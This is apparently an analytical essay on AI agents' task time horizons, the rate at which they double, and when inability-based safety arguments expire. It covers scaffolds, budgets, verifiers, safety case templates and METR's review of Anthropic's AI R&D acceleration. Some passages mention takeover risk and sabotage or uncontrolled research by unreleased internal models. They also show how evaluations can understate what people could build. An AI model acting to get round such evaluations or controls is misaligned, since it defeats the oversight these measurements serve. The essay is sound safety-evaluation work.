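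New tests can also saturate soon after researchers build them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network to test whether models could break in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra had already succeeded in every run it finished.

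At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about 2.6-fold in the five months it took to build the network. AISI stressed that its results show the models' minimum capabilities. The models it tested lacked the safeguards against cyberattacks in OpenAI's public versions, so not every customer can get the same results.

The longer tasks in METR's November update should make it possible to estimate upper limits again for a while. But Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cotra had predicted in March that her colleagues at METR might struggle to create software tasks long enough for the models of late 2026.

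### The expiry calculation

If horizons grow at a steady rate, the time until a limit expires is

t = D × log₂(H/h)

- t is the time until the horizon reaches the level at which the argument fails.
- D is the doubling time.
- H is the horizon at which the argument fails.
- h is the horizon today.

For a 160-hour project and an agent with a 12-hour horizon, H/h is 13.3, or 3.7 doublings. These take about 13 months at 3.6 months each and 26 months at seven months each, which is close to the long-run rate. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a new model's horizon would reach 160 hours in about March 2027 at the faster rate and April 2028 at the slower one. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours at its release in September 2026, only two doublings remained, which would take until April 2027 at the faster rate or November 2027 at the slower one.

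The time until the horizon reaches a project's length grows more slowly than the length itself. A 1,000-hour project, about six months of work, is 4.6 doublings beyond a 40-hour horizon, or 17 months at the faster rate. Sumner estimated that the Bun port would take about 6,000 hours, which is six times as long but adds only another nine months.

All these dates mark when an agent would have a 50% chance of completing the project in one attempt. An inability argument should fail well before then. With a 10% chance per attempt, seven independent attempts would succeed at least once about 52% of the time. The date when the argument fails therefore depends on how much risk a developer accepts, and it also depends on the survival curve. The table gives the waiting time for the 12-hour agent and the 160-hour project, with a doubling time of 3.6 months and the same three curves as before.

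| Chance of success at which the limit expires | Constant hazard | Weibull (k = 0.7) | Logistic (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| 10% | 7 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 1% | 4 months | Already expired | Already expired |

A developer that tolerates a 10% chance and cannot rule out the logistic curve has two months instead of 13. Halving the growth rate would add only two months.

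Errors in the estimate of today's horizon also shift the dates. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 66 hours, the top of its interval, the wait for an even chance of success falls from 13 months to under five. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the wait is about 14 months using the 11.3-hour estimate and four months using the 71-hour estimate. An agent with a horizon above 270 hours would already have passed the threshold.

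The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less affected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. At the current pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the date when a limit expires by about four months.

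Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the date forward by one or two months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's human participants were stronger on the harder tasks. If they were, METR has underestimated how long those tasks would take a typical participant. Recent horizons would then be too low compared with older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR estimates.

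### Growth on real work

The calculation so far uses benchmark horizons. OpenAI's research tasks imply a horizon of three hours, which would take about 29 months to reach 160 hours if it doubled every five months, compared with about seven months for GPT-6 Astra's benchmark horizon. But the project might also take OpenAI's own researchers less than 160 hours.

Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap between benchmarks and real work is only about seven doublings, which would take around two years at 3.6 months each. He objects that horizons on real work are not doubling that fast, but his evidence is the slow growth of the 80% horizon. That horizon matters less here than the 50% horizon if someone can check the results and try again.

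### What can happen before the next review

A developer usually applies a safety argument for some period and then reviews it. Over six months, horizons would grow 3.2-fold at the current rate and 1.8-fold at a seven-month doubling time. If the developer also allows for unreleased models that are 60 days ahead, as METR did, it has to plan for eight months of growth, which is 4.7-fold at the current rate.

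If it uses the logistic curve and wants the chance of completing the 160-hour project to stay below 10% throughout those six months, the horizon must stay below about 18 hours. Today's horizon must therefore be below 3.8 hours. The top of the confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was already above that in November 2025, at 5 hours 50 minutes.

Capability grows unevenly, which is another problem for a fixed review date. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with more than twice its horizon. Even if the average trend predicts one doubling in the next four months, a single release could bring it next week. A developer can instead review the argument whenever a stronger model appears, provided somebody measures its horizon.

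METR says on its tracker that it may not have measurements for some time after a model's release and may skip some models entirely. It published its figure for GPT-6 Astra on 20 November, more than two months after that model's release. At about the same time, thezvi was reviewing the documentation for the model's successor in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Companies may also have newer models that they haven't released. thezvi notes that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration in the company's progress from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. These models don't matter for threats that require public access until they are released, but the risk of sabotage or uncontrolled research inside a company depends on its strongest internal model, which outsiders may not have measured.

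In November 2025, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In November 2026, it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra did. The first statement may still be true of the older model, but it no longer describes the best model OpenAI's customers can use.

### Thresholds for modules and weak steps

If people can divide a 160-hour project into 40 four-hour modules and check each one, an agent needs a useful success rate on four-hour tasks, not a 50% chance of completing the whole project. Opus 4.5 passed 50% on four-hour tasks in 2025, and shorter horizons can be enough. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would complete a four-hour module 36% of the time and need an average of 2.8 attempts for each. All 40 modules would take attempts equivalent to about 450 hours of human work, which is wasteful but possible. The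 horizon had therefore stopped limiting projects that divide this way before METR published its projection.

Growth matters more for projects with a step that people can neither avoid nor divide. If an agent has a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use, its horizon must double about four or five times before it has an even chance of completing a four-hour visual module. That would take 13 to 18 months if horizons for visual work doubled every 3.6 months, as they do for software. A developer would need to measure the growth rate for visual work separately.

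The formula can't estimate when research judgement will stop being a limit. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. A success rate of zero on one kind of task doesn't show how close the models are to succeeding, so it provides no time horizon for the formula. The limit could last for years, or a new model could remove it before the next review.

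## Stating the limit for a whole system and a budget

Someone can often complete a longer project with the same model by paying for more attempts, writing better tests or building a better scaffold. The fifth premise of the inability argument, however, is that no available scaffold or budget does much better than the one tested. A developer who wants to defend that premise has to say which scaffolds and budgets it covers.

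### A limit that includes the budget

Define L(S, B, q) as the longest project that a system completes with probability q or higher within a given budget.

- S is the system, meaning the model together with its scaffold, tools and verifiers.
- B is the budget, in money, tokens or attempts. If people help, it includes their hours.
- q is the chance of success.

The 50% time horizon is roughly the special case in which S is one agent in the evaluator's scaffold, B allows one attempt and q is one half. Changing only the budget can greatly change the answer.

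In the example of the 160-hour project, agents build 40 four-hour modules, each attempt succeeds 79.4% of the time, and a perfect verifier sends every faulty module back for another attempt. If the budget covers n attempts, the chance of finishing is the chance that at least 40 out of n attempts succeed:

P(n) = Σ (n choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j from 40 to n

A budget of 45 module attempts finishes the project about 7.5% of the time, 50 attempts about 54% and 60 about 99%. If each attempt cost $50, raising the budget from $2,250 to $3,000 would make an unlikely project nearly certain to finish. The project takes about 50 attempts on average, so a spending limit rules it out only if it covers about that many attempts or fewer. The chance of success falls below 1% only when the limit is 42 attempts or fewer.

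The next table instead gives the longest project for each chance of success, again assuming a constant hazard and a 12-hour horizon.

| Chance of success | One agent, one attempt | 50 attempts at four-hour modules, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 144 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 160 hours |
| 1% | 80 hours | 184 hours |

The limit depends heavily on how much risk a developer will accept when there is a single attempt, but hardly at all when there are 50 checked attempts. Doubling the 50-attempt budget roughly doubles every figure in the last column. The choice of survival curve also matters less than it does with a single attempt. Under the Weibull curve, an agent finishes the 160-hour project only 15% of the time with 50 attempts, but nearly 90% of the time with 60.

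If the verifier makes mistakes, more money eventually stops helping. Suppose it accepts 5% of faulty modules, and faults in different modules are independent. Then even with an unlimited budget, the longest project with a 90% chance of a faultless result is about 32 hours, and the longest with a 50% chance is about 212 hours. A developer can therefore argue for a limit much better by showing that nobody has a good verifier for that kind of project than by citing the price of tokens.

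The claim also has to specify the kind of project. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all but one of the tests for gotree, a project that would take a person weeks, but it could easily fail at a much shorter project with nothing to compare its work against. A single "longest project" for all software would hide this difference.

### METR's checks on tokens and scaffolds

METR tested part of the fifth premise when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had ever used, partly because the model's interface lacked a setting that METR's scaffold relied on, and the scaffold used more tokens per action without it. To see how much the budget mattered, METR calculated performance at lower token limits, counting any attempt that had not finished within the limit as a failure. The model made good use of its tokens, but the gains beyond 5 million were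 modest.

METR also tried two other scaffolds. The model's estimated 50% horizon was below an hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. A simple scaffold that summarised long conversations also seemed to do worse. METR could not run either on exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that Codex is suited to a slightly different way of working from the one METR's tasks require.

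These checks are good evidence that METR had not held the model back with a small budget or an obviously poor scaffold. But they also show that the same model's horizon can differ almost threefold between two professionally built scaffolds. The fact that two alternatives did worse doesn't tell us much about how well a scaffold designed for one particular program would do. Anthropic's novel scaffold for Opus 4.6 more than doubled the speed-up the model achieved in the standard setup.

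The token check covers only one agent continuing one attempt, and an agent that has misunderstood the task may spend its extra tokens pursuing the same mistake. Someone with 30 million tokens could instead run six attempts of 5 million each. On a task that the agent completes half the time, six independent attempts would include at least one success 98% of the time. The real figure would be lower on average, since GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, but METR's results for longer single attempts can't show how much lower.

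The token budget for a whole project is also much larger than for one attempt. Fifty attempts at modules, with 32 million tokens each, would use 1.6 billion tokens. METR's suite contained hardly any tasks big enough to justify using that many tokens, or to occupy 16 agents for two weeks as the C compiler did. So the checks support the claim that a single agent could not do much better on METR's tasks, but they don't show what many agents could do together on one long project.

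METR thought another scaffold might give a longer horizon, but probably not one long enough to change its conclusions. That is reasonable for its conclusions about takeover, which had wide margins, but less reassuring for a single program that somebody badly wants to build. OpenAI's assurance that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically doesn't rule out a longer horizon, because customers can write new scaffolds after the evaluation ends.

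### From proxy tasks to a safety case

Developers who make inability arguments usually can't test the harmful project itself, so they test something similar. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, set out how such an argument could work for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They start from the claim that a model's abilities pose no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into more and more specific claims, each with its own evidence. The argument has four parts:

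1. Risk models describe how the model could contribute to harm.
2. Proxy tasks stand in for the abilities that each risk model requires.
3. Evaluation settings specify the conditions under which the model attempts those tasks.
4. The results show whether the model can do them.

Goemans and colleagues offered this as a proof of concept. Its main advantage is that it makes developers write down assumptions they would otherwise leave implicit.

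For a long building project, a risk model might describe a small group that uses a model to write an attack program that would take an expert six months. The proxy tasks might be a few pieces of that program. The settings, which are the third part, would include the tools, the number of attempts and the spending limit, so S and B belong there. The settings also depend on elicitation, which is the evaluators' effort to get the best performance out of a model through better prompts, better tools and more attempts. If elicitation is weak, a failure may only show that the evaluators didn't try hard enough.

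The choice of proxy task matters just as much. If the agent fails at a module that every workable design requires, after many attempts with a reliable test and several good scaffolds, that is strong evidence that people couldn't complete the whole project with it, at least if they can't build the module themselves or give it to another model. Failing to build the entire program in one attempt is much weaker evidence, because the group in the risk model would not work that way.

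*Safety cases for frontier AI*, another 2024 sketch, leaves a similar gap. Its example of an inability argument holds that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The system in the example is widely released, and many users can interact with it freely. What the system can do when it tries is a narrower question than what all those users can do with it. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of completing a harmful project, and their attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. The researchers did not claim that their sketch would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

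*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In the industries that developed them, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they decommission the system. This practice suits a limit that depends on a budget, because such a limit can become outdated even without a new model. If the price of tokens halves, the same money buys twice as many attempts, and in the 40-module example L roughly doubles.

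A defensible limit might read: "Teams completed none of 59 projects of a certain kind, each of which would take a skilled person 500 hours. They used this model, the best scaffold that five engineers could build in two months, tests written by experts and $20,000 per project." If the projects were a fair sample and their outcomes were independent, the success rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 5% would produce 59 failures in a row slightly less than one time in 20.

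If each project cost roughly as much as the C compiler, collecting this evidence from 59 projects would cost about $1.2 million. Getting below 1% would take 299 failures and cost about $6 million.

The developer would also have to report how the agents' progress changed as spending rose. If they stopped making progress after $5,000, the lack of progress over the remaining $15,000 is evidence that something other than money was limiting them. If they were still finishing modules when the budget ran out, as Opus 4.6 was still improving its version of Pkl, the result is a limit for that budget and gives little evidence about a larger one.

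### Measuring the effect on research directly

One way to assess the threat that AI will speed up AI research is to measure automation directly instead of inferring the danger from tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for this, because capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have really automated, or whether automation helps capabilities more than safety. A measure of how fast a company's research is going already includes the effects of the models, scaffolds, budgets and people it uses, so nobody has to guess the best S or the largest B.

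Anthropic adopted a threshold of this kind in the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automating research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, must plausibly be the cause of the acceleration.

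The first condition was already a problem in August. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident that the speed-up was still less than twofold, because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate". The private version of its August risk report put the speed-up closer to twofold than the public one did. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from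 Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

METR published that review on 5 November 2026 together with its broader assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week investigation by METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration, with a range of 1.3 to 3, relative to Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

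The part of the evidence that METR could publish depends a good deal on the method. The main estimate from benchmark scores is 1.9, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

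Outsiders can't easily judge whether the rest of the evidence is firmer, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report, which was about 100 pages long according to thezvi. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the second condition of Anthropic's threshold is about causes, so the public has to take METR's word for the part that matters most.

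Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in the filing for its stock-market listing. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her reading is plausible, though METR's range extends well below two, and its baseline is the rate over a whole period, which may not be the fastest sustained rate, as the policy requires.

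### How much the AI does by itself

METR's threshold of a tenfold speed-up in its 2025 report concerned researchers, so it isn't directly comparable with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra gives a rough conversion in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as from more computing power for training. If better algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
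2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings her estimate to about ten.

Cotra stresses that the result is very uncertain. It is particularly sensitive to the second step. If labour accounted for 70% of the process instead of half, the range would be about 2.7 to 4.8 times.

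Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model gave a similar number, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But the figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and in its May review METR had cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

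If Cotra's estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers reached roughly the speed-up that METR had worried about with AI mainly assisting them. METR had expected such a speed-up to require nearly full automation of engineering. In McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI working on its own cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models. METR also saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

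According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These missed forecasts are a good reason to measure research progress directly instead of inferring it from what agents can do alone. However, the measurement was slow, since METR dates the faster progress from October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later. The models behind the latest gains were also unreleased, so no outsider could have tested them without Anthropic's permission.

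Direct measurement works for research because research speeds up gradually, so a company can notice a 20% acceleration and respond before it becomes a doubling. When a group secretly builds one harmful program, others have no series of measurements to track, and the first visible outcome may be the attack itself. For such threats, developers still have to estimate what people could build with a given system and budget before anyone builds it.
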